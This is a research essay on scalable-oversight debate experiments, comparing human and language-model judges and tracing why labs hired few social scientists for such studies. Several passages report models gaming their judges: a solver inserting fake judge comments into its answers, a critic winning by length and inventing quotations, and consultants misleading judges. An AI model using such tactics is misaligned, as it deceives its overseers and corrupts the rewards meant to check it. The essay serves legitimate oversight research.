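Google DeepMind seems to have recovered some social science expertise. In a post about their paper, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe designing help for raters as a question for human-computer interaction, cognitive science, psychology, philosophy and education, and say their team has worked to expand its interdisciplinary expertise. The paper lists its authors' employers but not their degrees, so the list does not show whether the team hired social scientists or learned from their work. The methods resemble experimental psychology, with separate groups of raters for each kind of help, repeated baselines and a measure of excessive trust. However, the comparison behind the paper's best result lacked an unassisted group working at the same time.

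## Language models in place of human judges

Sandwiching studies used people as judges. In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, followed the simplified design of Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* but replaced the non-experts with language models "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". Because these models stand in for people, the researchers need evidence that they judge as people do. They would not need that evidence if they were studying the judge that developers will actually use.

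### How a model judge works

A model judge receives a question, the possible answers, a transcript of the arguments and instructions for judging. It replies with its choice and sometimes a probability. Researchers score the choices against an answer key, as they do with human judges, and compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy after a consultancy or with no help.

The judge has to know less than the debaters, which researchers can arrange by hiding information from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science-fiction stories from the same collection as the New York University group. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments. Software compared each quotation with the story and told the judge whether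 the words matched. Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right.

Researchers can also use a weaker model as the judge and show it everything the debaters see. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 with questions in mathematics, logic, science and other subjects. This setup is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, because a very capable AI system will probably reason better than its overseers as well as know more. It also makes debate harder to test, because a judge that sees the whole problem can solve it alone and ignore the arguments. Khan and colleagues had already tried this setup, with Claude 2 judging debates between copies of GPT-4. Debate did not help, and they suspected that the judge was too poor at weighing arguments.

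Model judges need some precautions that people do not. Many favour an answer because of its position, or favour the longer argument. Khan and colleagues showed the model judge every debate twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time, and kept each transcript under 900 words. Their human judges had almost no preference for either position.

### People and models judging the same questions

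The experiment by Khan and colleagues is a good test of using models in place of human judges, because people and models judged debates about the same questions. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The table shows the share of questions that judges got right, where guessing would give 50%.

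| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

People were more accurate than the model in every condition that both faced. Both did better with debate than with consultancy, by 22 points for the model and 10 for people. A team with only a model judge would have identified the better method but measured more than twice the advantage that people showed.

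The human trial also gave results that a model could not have supplied. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21, dropping those who often disagreed with the other judges or explained their verdicts badly. They did not select by accuracy because in real use nobody would know the right answers. Afterwards, they found that ranking people by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Irving and Askell had asked whether researchers could tell good judges from bad ones without an independent source of truth, and in this trial they could. The method would fail if most judges shared the same mistaken belief, because it would then remove the people who were right.

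When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts on a question, giving confident judges more weight, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different transcript, so the gain may come from averaging out bad debates as well as bad judging. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

Khan and colleagues also concluded that people and models "differ in what they are persuaded by", a result that matters more for using models as substitutes. They rated debaters by how often they convinced model judges, using the Elo system from chess. A version of GPT-4-Turbo scored 141, a version of Claude 2.1 scored 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 scored −60. When people were the judges, debates between copies of Claude 2.1 and debates between copies of GPT-3.5 produced very similar results, despite the 139-point gap. People's results differed more between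 GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which were only 62 points apart. Debate training rewards whatever persuades the judge, so debaters trained with a model judge may learn tactics that would not work on people and miss some that would.

### What researchers save

Khan and colleagues ran their human experiments over eleven weeks and collected 6,476 verdicts. They paid the judges $35 an hour for more than a thousand hours, which comes to at least $35,000, or about nine minutes of work and $5.40 per verdict.

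The researchers also ran short of questions. People remember what they have read, so a judge who had seen one question about a story could not judge another about the same story. This left 200 usable questions for all the human experiments, and 47 for the final test. A model keeps no memory of a story between debates, so the researchers could use the same 291 questions to compare 20 debaters in a tournament of about 23,000 debates. It took four days for a set of different judges to judge all the tournament debates.

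Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 from models. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used about five million model calls, both to write arguments and to judge them, on 128 questions from each of nine sets. If people had judged every question once with a debate, once with a consultancy and once with no help, the work would have taken about 530 hours. At the rate Khan and colleagues paid, that would have cost about $19,000, which Google DeepMind could have afforded.

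Kenton and colleagues also tested the effects of changing the number of debate turns, having the debaters speak at the same time, letting them choose the best of several drafts, showing the judge worked examples, having the judge reason step by step, and changing the order of the answers. With human judges, each test would have needed more verdicts, preferably on new questions. Most of these changes had little effect, and a team that had to wait weeks for each result would probably have tried fewer.

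Using language models as judges saves much more when researchers train a debater. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge gave eight verdicts on every answer, and the average was the reward. At that rate, all 6,476 human verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected would have covered about 810 answers.

### Nine sets of questions and no human judges

Before a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, researchers had mainly tested debate between models on reading questions where the judge could not see the text. The study used three sets of such questions and added five in which nothing was hidden from the judge, plus one with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the debates, and four models of different strengths judged them.

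Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Kenton and colleagues did not make much of this, because a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time is an easy opponent. The more demanding comparison is with the judge answering alone. On the hidden-text questions, three of the four judges did better with debate. On the others, the result depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse with debate than alone.
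- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate.

Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because one of the other two models was too weak to learn much from the arguments and the other was at least as strong as the debaters. With the two informative judges, debate gave a small benefit or none. Their choice of judges is sensible, but the result depends heavily on which model stands in for the human. A human judge would have been weaker than the debaters in some subjects and stronger in others, and none of the models matches that.

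In some experiments, the consultant chose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. Consultants chose correctly on 88% of questions where the text was hidden from the judge and 84% of questions where the judge saw everything. The judges agreed with a consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent could reply, the judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

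Kenton and colleagues called their language-model judges "stand-ins for human judges" and listed the absence of people as a limitation. They suspected that the models were better at answering questions than at judging debates, because developers mostly train and test models on direct questions. They suggested comparing the models with people, but said the most immediate next step was to train the debaters. Kenton and several of the same colleagues published that training study in 2026, again with a model as the only judge.

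### When a model is the intended judge

In 2023, Anthropic began training models to debate, with another model as the judge. Its researchers trained a model based on Claude 2 to write arguments about stories hidden from the judge, and also trained the judge. The judge's accuracy on 500 questions that it had not seen in training rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the accuracy of a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The team listed experiments with people among its next steps.

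The New York University group also trained debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had copies of a model debate each other over reading questions with two answers, and trained the model to win. They report that the judge became more accurate.

In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, one model solved competition-style mathematics problems and a weaker model, acting as judge, rewarded the answers it judged correct. The researchers kept the right answers out of training and used them to track how the judge's verdicts drifted from the truth. Without debate, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to put fake comments from the judge in its answers, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words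 to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then gave the same model a second role as a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic, and did not decline afterwards. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The steadier accuracy matters more than the small gain of two points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

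The critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no limit on length, it won almost every time by writing more, so the researchers penalised critiques over a set limit of up to 150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless such measures restrain it. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solver's answer.

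These facts describe how a particular model fails. A person would probably not believe a solver that pretended to be the judge, but might believe an invented quotation in a long solution. Kenton and colleagues accept that people overseeing a superhuman system may fail in quite different ways.

Elasky and colleagues give another reason to use a model as the judge, one that would apply even if human judges worked for free. People usually label a model's outputs in batches, and training changes the model before the labels arrive. The labels may then describe outputs that the model no longer produces. A model judge can label outputs immediately.

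Without training any models, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate would give more accurate rewards, using five pairs of a stronger and a weaker model on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. They scored the judge with equal weight on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. For three of the pairs, a critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge stopped approving wrong answers. It made no difference for the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

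Nearly all the benefit came from giving the judge a critique before the verdict, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This result is useful to a developer who wants a cheap source of rewards, but it is weak evidence about people, who may need a rebuttal to see that a criticism is wrong.

### How well models imitate people

Carro and colleagues compared people and models on debates with no hidden information. They wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, about each of ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for each statement over three rounds. Participants chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The five experiments had 507 participants, roughly half of whom started with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

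In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The table compares the human judges with model judges that the researchers had not told what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
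| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

A researcher who used only GPT-5.2 as the judge would have concluded that debate helps, one who used only GPT-4o that it has no effect, and one who used only Gemma that it does serious harm. None of these models started from the same baseline as the human judges, probably because their training data contained the facts.

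The human result is weaker than its p-value makes it look. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so people who simply guessed again would also have improved on average. A score of 53 out of 92 is not significantly better than guessing (p is about 0.17), or than the 39 out of 80 that fits the consultancy group's result. The study compares the same people before and after the debate, and a significant change in one group but not in the other does not show that the two groups differ.

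Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different fact from the one debated, to test whether they had corrected their wider belief. Accuracy was 58.4% (plausible range 49% to 67%), up from 50.6% beforehand, but it was not significantly different from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). The researchers describe the benefit as carrying over to related subjects, but the range is so wide that the benefit might be as large as in the main experiment or might not exist.

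Among people, voting produced the largest gain, from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident judges' votes counted for more. Groups of models did not gain significantly from voting, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When copies of the same model discussed a question, a judge in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and did so more often when its own answer was right than when it was wrong. Copies of one model share their mistakes, so they are less able to outvote an error than seven different people are.

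### Simulated participants

Carro and colleagues wrote beliefs into the models' instructions so that the models would answer more like the study's human participants. Half the model judges received the correct general belief about a subject, and half received the mistaken one. In some tests with smaller models, they also added a demographic profile or altered the model's internal activity to strengthen the belief.

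The simulated judges responded to debate differently from the people. Debate corrected many more people than it misled, but Claude Sonnet 4 with the mistaken belief was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instructions, improved by about ten points overall. Carro and colleagues see a flaw in their instructions, which told each model to answer sincerely from its assigned point of view and also to change its mind if the debate gave good reasons. A model that keeps its mistaken belief may be following the first instruction rather than finding the debate unconvincing, and its answers do not show which.

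Simulated participants can also be too accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Carro and colleagues found that models with personas matching the participants judged more accurately than the participants did. Although greater accuracy is desirable in a judge, it makes a model less useful for predicting how people judge.

Seventy-five thousand simulated verdicts can measure very precisely how a few models judge, but they cannot reduce the difference between those models and people. Researchers can measure this difference only by testing people on the same material, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Without such tests, a narrow margin of error gives a false impression of certainty about human judgment.

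How much the differences between model and human judges matter depends on the research question. To drop the worst of twenty debate formats before paying for a human trial, a researcher needs only a model that ranks them roughly as people would, and the results of Khan and colleagues suggest that a strong model can sometimes do this. Liu and colleagues used models this way to select manipulated debates to show to people. But a researcher studying how a debater might exploit human bias needs a judge with that bias, and a model's preference for the longer or the first argument does not predict a person's overconfidence or prejudice.

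### Could model judges have caused the change?

Model judges appeared too late to explain why OpenAI's experiments with people ended in 2020. In 2023, Khan and colleagues still got confusing results when GPT-3.5 and Claude judged their debates. Weaker models were easily misled by trivial details, and the researchers advised others to use a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo. They had begun using that model in November 2023, and it was far more capable than any model available in 2020.

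The expectation that language models would replace human judges may not be what discouraged human experiments. The model judges proposed in 2018 were to learn from human verdicts, which was a reason to collect more of them, and Barnes and Christiano gave a different reason for their change of direction.

The availability of model judges is a much better explanation for the later move away from human judges. Khan and colleagues used both kinds, but within five months Kenton and colleagues were using only models, citing cost, speed and the precedent set by Khan and colleagues. This may also help explain why labs did not return to human debate judges once AI debaters were good enough. But it cannot explain why labs ran so few experiments with human judges between 2021 and 2023, when there was no adequate substitute for them.

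The group at New York University, which had no product to sell, published its model-judge paper in September 2024, two months after Google DeepMind's. The large number of verdicts that training needs seems to explain the switch to model judges better than disappointment with human judges does, since the group had just had its first positive result with people.

The university is not a fully independent case, though. The paper by Khan and colleagues lists Bowman under Anthropic. In the acknowledgements of *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the university team thanks Khan, Kenton and Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at Anthropic, for their advice, and OpenAI for free access to its models. The university team may have chosen a model judge because training required one or because the people it worked with were already using them, and either reason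 would apply equally well to a lab.

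## Product and policy demand for social scientists

Labs may have stopped recruiting people to judge debates after 2024 because models had become capable judges, but that doesn't explain why the psychologists and economists at those labs mostly did other work. The usual explanation is that labs hire researchers to answer questions from customers, regulators and the public. Customers want models they find useful, governments ask what AI will do to employment, and journalists ask whether chatbots can change people's minds. In 2019 few people outside the field were asking how well humans would supervise systems that knew more than they did, because no such systems existed.

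The hiring record mostly shows AI labs creating new social science jobs in subjects other than oversight, although a few people did move out of oversight research. "Drift" suggests that demand drew social scientists away from oversight, but the record fits better with labs hiring people who had never worked on it, while oversight jobs stayed rare.

### What became of OpenAI's 2019 posts

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* announced OpenAI's positions for social scientists. It said the experiments would not require a background in machine learning, and that such a background was not enough to run them. The plan was a small part of the company's work. Irving's slides from April 2019 showed OpenAI divided into capabilities, safety and policy. Only one of the four safety teams, Reflection, worked on learning from human judgments. The policy division dealt with governments, other labs and the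 non-technical side of releasing AI systems.

OpenAI seems to have filled few of the posts with social scientists. Long Ouyang, a Stanford-trained cognitive psychologist who worked with Barnes on the debate experiments, comes closest to the researcher OpenAI asked for, but it is unclear whether he joined through the advert.

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. That October, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* advertised two roles on the Reflection team, one for a machine-learning engineer and one for a machine-learning researcher. The timing fits the demand explanation well, since the post appeared nearly three months before Barnes and Christiano announced that they were turning away from human experiments. But neither role was for a social scientist. Selling a commercial model may have changed the team's work without creating new work for social scientists,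 and Barnes and Christiano gave a different reason for their change of direction.

Jobs like those of 2019 remained scarce at other labs too. In about 2022, DeepMind advertised for one person to help with experiments on people. An applicant reported that the early stages of the hiring process covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on human subjects. A cognitive scientist who had spent several years looking at such careers estimated that the whole field offered zero to two of these jobs a year. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that no large group of social scientists left oversight for other work.

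OpenAI kept hiring for oversight but described the work differently. One of the seven duties in its recent job advert *Researcher, Alignment* is to design and evaluate scalable oversight methods and new ways for people and AI systems to interact. OpenAI accepts a doctorate in cognitive science but also wants strong engineering skills, particularly in designing and optimising large machine-learning systems. Many experimental psychologists who could have applied in 2019 would now have to learn those skills first.

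The salary for that post starts at $295,000, enough to pay for about 18 of the $16,000 experiments described earlier. The researcher costs a lab far more than the participants do, so the lab's most important decision about human-judge experiments is whether to employ someone to run them.

### What the labs hired social scientists to do

The table gives an early date for each main subject outside oversight. Some dates mark a new team and others an appointment or a publication, so work on a subject may have begun earlier.

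| Subject | Lab and date | Purpose | Example of a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | DeepMind, October 2017 | Study the ethical and social effects of AI | Iason Gabriel, a political theorist |
| Human feedback | OpenAI, by 2022 | Make GPT-3 follow users' instructions | Long Ouyang, a cognitive psychologist |
| Societal impacts | Anthropic, by 2022 | Study how models affect society | Deep Ganguli, a computational neuroscientist |
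| Persuasion | Anthropic, April 2024 | Measure how well models change people's opinions | Stuart Ritchie, a psychologist |
| Economic effects | OpenAI, October 2024, and Anthropic, February 2025 | Measure how AI affects work and the economy | Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist |

Gabriel and Ganguli are not social scientists in the narrow sense of people trained to design studies of human behaviour. When the labs seek expertise on society, they are therefore partly seeking philosophers and computer scientists who write about it.

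DeepMind set up its ethics unit more than a year before Irving and Askell's call, so the people it hired cannot have drifted away from a programme that did not exist. The work on persuasion and economics came at least three years after OpenAI's debate experiments ended. From 2022 onwards, those subjects could have absorbed people whom labs might otherwise have hired for oversight, but Chatterji, a business professor at Duke University, was never likely to organise debate experiments. Forecasting employment requires different people from testing whether judges can spot a false argument.

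Persuasion experiments are much closer to oversight experiments. Anthropic's researchers asked people how far they agreed with a claim, showed them an argument written by a model or a person, and then asked again. An oversight experiment has nearly the same design and mainly adds a correct answer, so that researchers can tell whether the argument moved people towards the truth. A lab that could run one experiment could have run the other with the same website and recruitment service. Skill and cost therefore don't explain the choice of subject, but demand explains it fairly well. OpenAI had named persuasion in December 2023 as one of four risks it would track in its models, and the public understood the danger without needing an explanation of scalable oversight.

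OpenAI's job adverts show how widely it came to use social scientists. *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, an OpenAI advert from about October 2024, described a team with backgrounds in economics, political science, law and philosophy, among other fields. The team was to measure and forecast the company's effects on the world and recommend policies to OpenAI and others. OpenAI also advertised for a researcher to study its models' effects on society and ways for the public to help shape the models' values. James Donovan, OpenAI's head of learning and cognitive outcomes research, works between research and product to improve its models for education, according to his speaker profile for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference.

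In 2026 OpenAI sought organisational psychologists and behavioural economists to analyse data on its own staff and study how people and AI make decisions together. In another advert, it sought people with an advanced degree in quantitative psychology, economics or a related field to work on the fairness of automated employment decisions. By then, a psychologist could find work in OpenAI's personnel research more easily than in a programme like the one of 2019. The company clearly had the money to employ social scientists and was willing to do so.

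### Researchers who changed subject

Ouyang is the clearest case of a social scientist who moved from oversight experiments to product-related work. After the debate experiments, he led the research behind InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows users' instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, trained it on labellers' demonstrations and rankings. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Christiano and Askell were co-authors. Andresen (2022), in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, wrote that Ouyang was still looking for ways to use human feedback to make GPT-3 more helpful, truthful and harmless.

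Product demand probably affected research about people most by favoring data on what customers prefer over data on whether their judgments are correct. A company can improve a product by predicting which answers people will like, and it can collect that information from users every day. It has no similar source of data on whether people were right to like those answers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, relied on a great deal of human judgment. The oversight experiments of 2019 also relied on human judges but, unlike InstructGPT, were meant to find out where the judges fail.

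*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that satisfying users can conflict with helping them supervise a model. Users prefer fluent, agreeable answers that inspire confidence, even when these make them less sceptical and too reliant on the system. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that people are supervising a model well. OpenAI's advert for a *Research Engineer, Human-Centered AI*, now closed, described a job that combined explaining or predicting people's preferences, behaviour and satisfaction with developing scalable oversight methods. OpenAI welcomed an interest or background in cognitive science or the social sciences. Someone in that job would get much quicker results from the work on preferences.

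Ouyang still did some oversight work, co-writing OpenAI's 2022 study of model-written critiques. Askell, a philosopher, went to Anthropic and came to lead its work on the character of its language model, Claude. Like the 2019 paper, her later work concerns what people want from AI, but it does not depend on testing judges. Both moved while the Reflection team was breaking up, so demand was not the only influence on their moves.

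Irving moved towards policy himself. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that policy was the main reason he joined the institute that became UK AISI, where he had access to officials, national-security staff and other governments. In a 2024 interview with TIME, he said that labs could not easily put safety ahead of economic pressures even if they wanted to. His eight years in industry make this useful testimony about the environment there, but he was talking about safety research in general, not human-judge experiments specifically.

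Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, moved in the opposite direction. He worked at Google DeepMind on using language models to help groups find common ground, then became a research director at UK AISI and helped write its case for studying human supervision. Ouyang is the only researcher in the table who had worked on an oversight experiment before turning to the subject listed there. The table therefore shows one clear departure from oversight research in about five years, and Ouyang left only partly.

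Irving and the other founders of Resolution thought most safety research at labs had narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all of them empirical, and that people who join a lab to try something else find it difficult to resist urgent work on current systems. They had an incentive to say so, since they were recruiting people who might otherwise have gone to a lab. But they also expected the same pull at Resolution, which has no products, so urgency can come from the speed of AI progress as well as from customers.

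### Researchers with no product to sell

If product demand were the main cause, social scientists in institutions without products should have taken up the 2019 questions. Universities had thousands of suitable people, and many did study AI, as the 106 experiments on human and AI performance reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. But few studied oversight of systems more capable than their users. University psychologists, like social scientists at the labs, tended to study the AI systems that people already used.

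Product demand did not keep social scientists out of oversight research everywhere. The best counterexample is Modulo Research, the independent group behind the confirmation-bias study. Its leader, Gabriel Recchia, is a cognitive scientist who had worked at Cambridge on how people understand evidence about risk. Open Philanthropy paid for the group's experiments, which suggests that such work needed a funder who wanted the answer and a researcher trained to get it. At least one lab, Google DeepMind, had both. Sophie Bridgers, a cognitive scientist there, was first author of the post describing how her team widened its expertise to improve human ratings.

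UK AISI is a harder test of the demand explanation because it is a government body with nothing to sell, it employs cognitive scientists, and Irving was its chief scientist. It also faces strong policy demand, because ministers want to know about the risks of AI now. Its Human Influence team runs large randomised trials and studies when, why and how AI systems change people's attitudes and behaviour, including through persuasion, manipulation, flattery and emotional relationships with chatbots. These subjects are close to the ones the labs chose. The institute therefore had the skills to test human judges on a large scale, but it used many of those skills to answer questions governments were already asking.

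The alignment team did the institute's oversight research. According to UK AISI's list of posts on debate, the team first focused on combining theory about what training converges on with evidence about the results of training. Its research agenda relied mainly on theory, and used machine learning and cognitive science to check that the theory applied to real models and to fill gaps "such as human input". Human judges were thus a secondary part of the programme even though its leader had co-written the 2019 call, and product demand cannot explain that.

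The institute asked other researchers for work closer to the original call. UK AISI's cognitive science agenda includes whether people can recognise a trustworthy answer by its tone or crispness, as they sometimes do with human experts, and whether they ask a strong model the questions that would best reveal a mistake. Another question is how much raters should rely on weaker AI assistants, since people may ignore their help or follow it uncritically. UK AISI also wants small trials of debate and similar methods to improve experimental design, and tests of whether slight changes in what people see produce very different results. The last question comes from the theory behind prover-estimator debate, which requires results to be stable under such changes.

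This was a request for proposals, which is weaker evidence of demand than a job opening. In the same programme, UK AISI asked for machine-learning experiments on debate like those of Khan and colleagues. It acknowledged that many of its alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate, and wanted to bring other areas up to a similar level of detail. The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science. It also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, though these are of little use to a psychologist whose main expense is paying participants.

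More than 800 people and groups applied, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute reported the first awards and named economics and cognitive science among the successful fields. It described three of the projects:

- LawZero, a nonprofit, is building an AI system that proposes hypotheses and checks them with a second component.
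- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI behaviour.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

None of the three is a study of human judges, though they are a small, deliberately varied selection from 60, and the rest may include some. But Bergemann and Morris, eminent social scientists whom the fund attracted to alignment, are working on mathematical models, so bringing social scientists into the field does not by itself produce experiments on people.

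Funding for the programme reached £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. OpenAI no longer had a programme of its own like the one of 2019, but it was helping to pay for a fund that invited such work from outside. The contribution is a modest sign of interest, and an easier commitment than a permanent team.

### Demand for human oversight in 2026

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that safety frameworks and regulations still require people to oversee AI systems, even as developers replace human feedback in training with feedback from models. The oversight requirement usually means that a person can check or stop a system already in use. A company can comply without measuring that person's accuracy, which may be why such rules created little demand for experiments with human judges.

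The labs' plans also leave less room for social scientists. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the labs combine training in good character with scalable oversight and heavy monitoring. By scalable oversight he meant training in which models supervise themselves and keep pace as they grow stronger. If a lab uses the term this way, a social scientist is not an obvious hire, because most of the work is engineering, as OpenAI's job adverts suggest.

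Some new jobs involve people's judgment more directly. In *Data Scientist, Safety*, OpenAI sought people to measure abuse of its products, run experiments on its policies and improve the workflows in which staff review harmful content. A psychologist could contribute a good deal there, but the reviewers mainly deal with abusive users rather than with a model that argues better than they do.

Auditing AI agents is closer to oversight. UK AISI wants trials in which people check suspicious actions flagged by an automated filter, in order to find cheap and effective procedures. Auditors will find it hard to stay alert because nearly everything they see will be harmless. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when they tested radar operators. Auditors may also have to read unfamiliar code. UK AISI wants to give them AI tools and measure the benefits and risks, much as sandwiching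 studies do.

When an agent does something its developers did not authorise, the lab has an immediate practical reason to want better auditors. Such incidents should increase demand for auditing research sooner than for debate, which is meant to protect against systems that do not exist yet. But they could reduce that demand if companies respond by adding more automated monitors. An auditing team needs to know how quickly a person can find sabotage, but it can do its job well without answering Irving and Askell's harder question of whether people can judge arguments about things they do not understand.

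Researchers who want that harder question studied have become more explicit. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, write that developers depend on human judgment at every stage of alignment, from choosing data to auditing finished systems, yet know remarkably little about it. They propose research on five limits of human supervisors:

1. Judgments are biased and change with context.
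2. People hold different and conflicting values.
3. Attention is limited, and so is the amount of output a person can check.
4. People reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise.
5. They cannot verify work that is beyond their expertise.

Irving and Summerfield are among the co-authors. The list is broader than the seven questions of 2019, which barely covered attention because nobody then expected one person to watch a stream of actions by AI agents.

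By the summer of 2026, however, some of the alignment team had left. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the team had joined with Timaeus, a research group in alignment theory, to found Resolution. Irving, now at Resolution, said he left the institute because his partner needed to be back in the United States, so his departure isn't evidence that the government lost interest in oversight. He described the alignment team's strategy at UK AISI as a bet on building up the field, whereas Resolution is investing heavily in automated research. Its initial areas are learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, model personas, the theory of agents and philosophy.

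Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded Modulo's experiments with human judges. Of that grant, $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Resolution has no customers or regulators, and one of its founders wrote the original call for social scientists. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and has not listed experiments on human judges among its research areas.

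## Publication rewards and company reputation

Researchers tend to choose work that will help their careers, and companies like research that makes them look good. Either incentive could have kept social scientists away from oversight experiments, but career incentives should have affected universities at least as much as labs, while concern for company reputation should have affected only labs.

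### Why reviewers might prefer model judges

In machine learning, a paper at a selective conference counts for about as much as a journal article does in other sciences. Reviewers for leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML often ask for extra comparisons, which authors have only days or weeks to supply. A team that uses a model as the judge can usually run these in time, but a team that uses human judges has to recruit again and may have no unused questions left.

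Reviewers also value breadth. Kenton and colleagues tested nine sets of questions in 2024, while the New York University group's 2023 human study used only one kind of question. Michael, a member of that group, mentioned this limitation when he presented the result in a 2024 talk.

Human trials also produce little that other researchers can reuse. Few people have a use for the debate study's 250 verdicts on science-fiction stories. In the same month as that study, several of the same researchers released GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that they hoped to use in later oversight experiments. Google DeepMind was testing debate on it within a year. The makers of a question set can collect citations from everyone who uses it.

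### Where the studies appeared

Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference. They take shorter, more preliminary papers, and publishing at one does less for a career. *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the second null result from New York University, appeared at a workshop. The table gives the venue for that paper and eight others.

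| Study | Judges | Result | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round, 2022 | People | No benefit from debate | Computational linguistics workshop |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds, 2022 | People | No benefit from debate | NeurIPS workshop |
| *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022 | People | People with a model beat either alone | Preprint, filed under human-computer interaction |
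| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | Debate beat consultancy | Preprint |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People and models | Debate beat consultancy | ICML, best paper award |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Models | Mixed | NeurIPS |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Models | Training debaters made the judge more accurate | Preprint |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025 | People and models | Debate beat consultancy | NeurIPS |
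| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People and models | Debate helped people but not most models | NeurIPS |

None of the four studies with only human judges appeared at a main conference, while four of the five with model judges did. This doesn't establish that reviewers prefer model judges, because the four human studies are also the oldest. They date from 2022 and 2023, when the topic was newer and models could not yet debate or judge well. Two of them also had null results. A preprint listing doesn't show whether the authors ever submitted the paper to a conference.

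The two New York University studies that Michael and Rein worked on make a fairer comparison, because much of the team was the same and both results were positive. The study with human judges was still listed only as a preprint in June 2025. The study with a model judge was also listed only as a preprint in November 2025 on *Julian Michael*, an online list of Michael's publications, so using a model as the judge had not yet led to a conference paper for the group.

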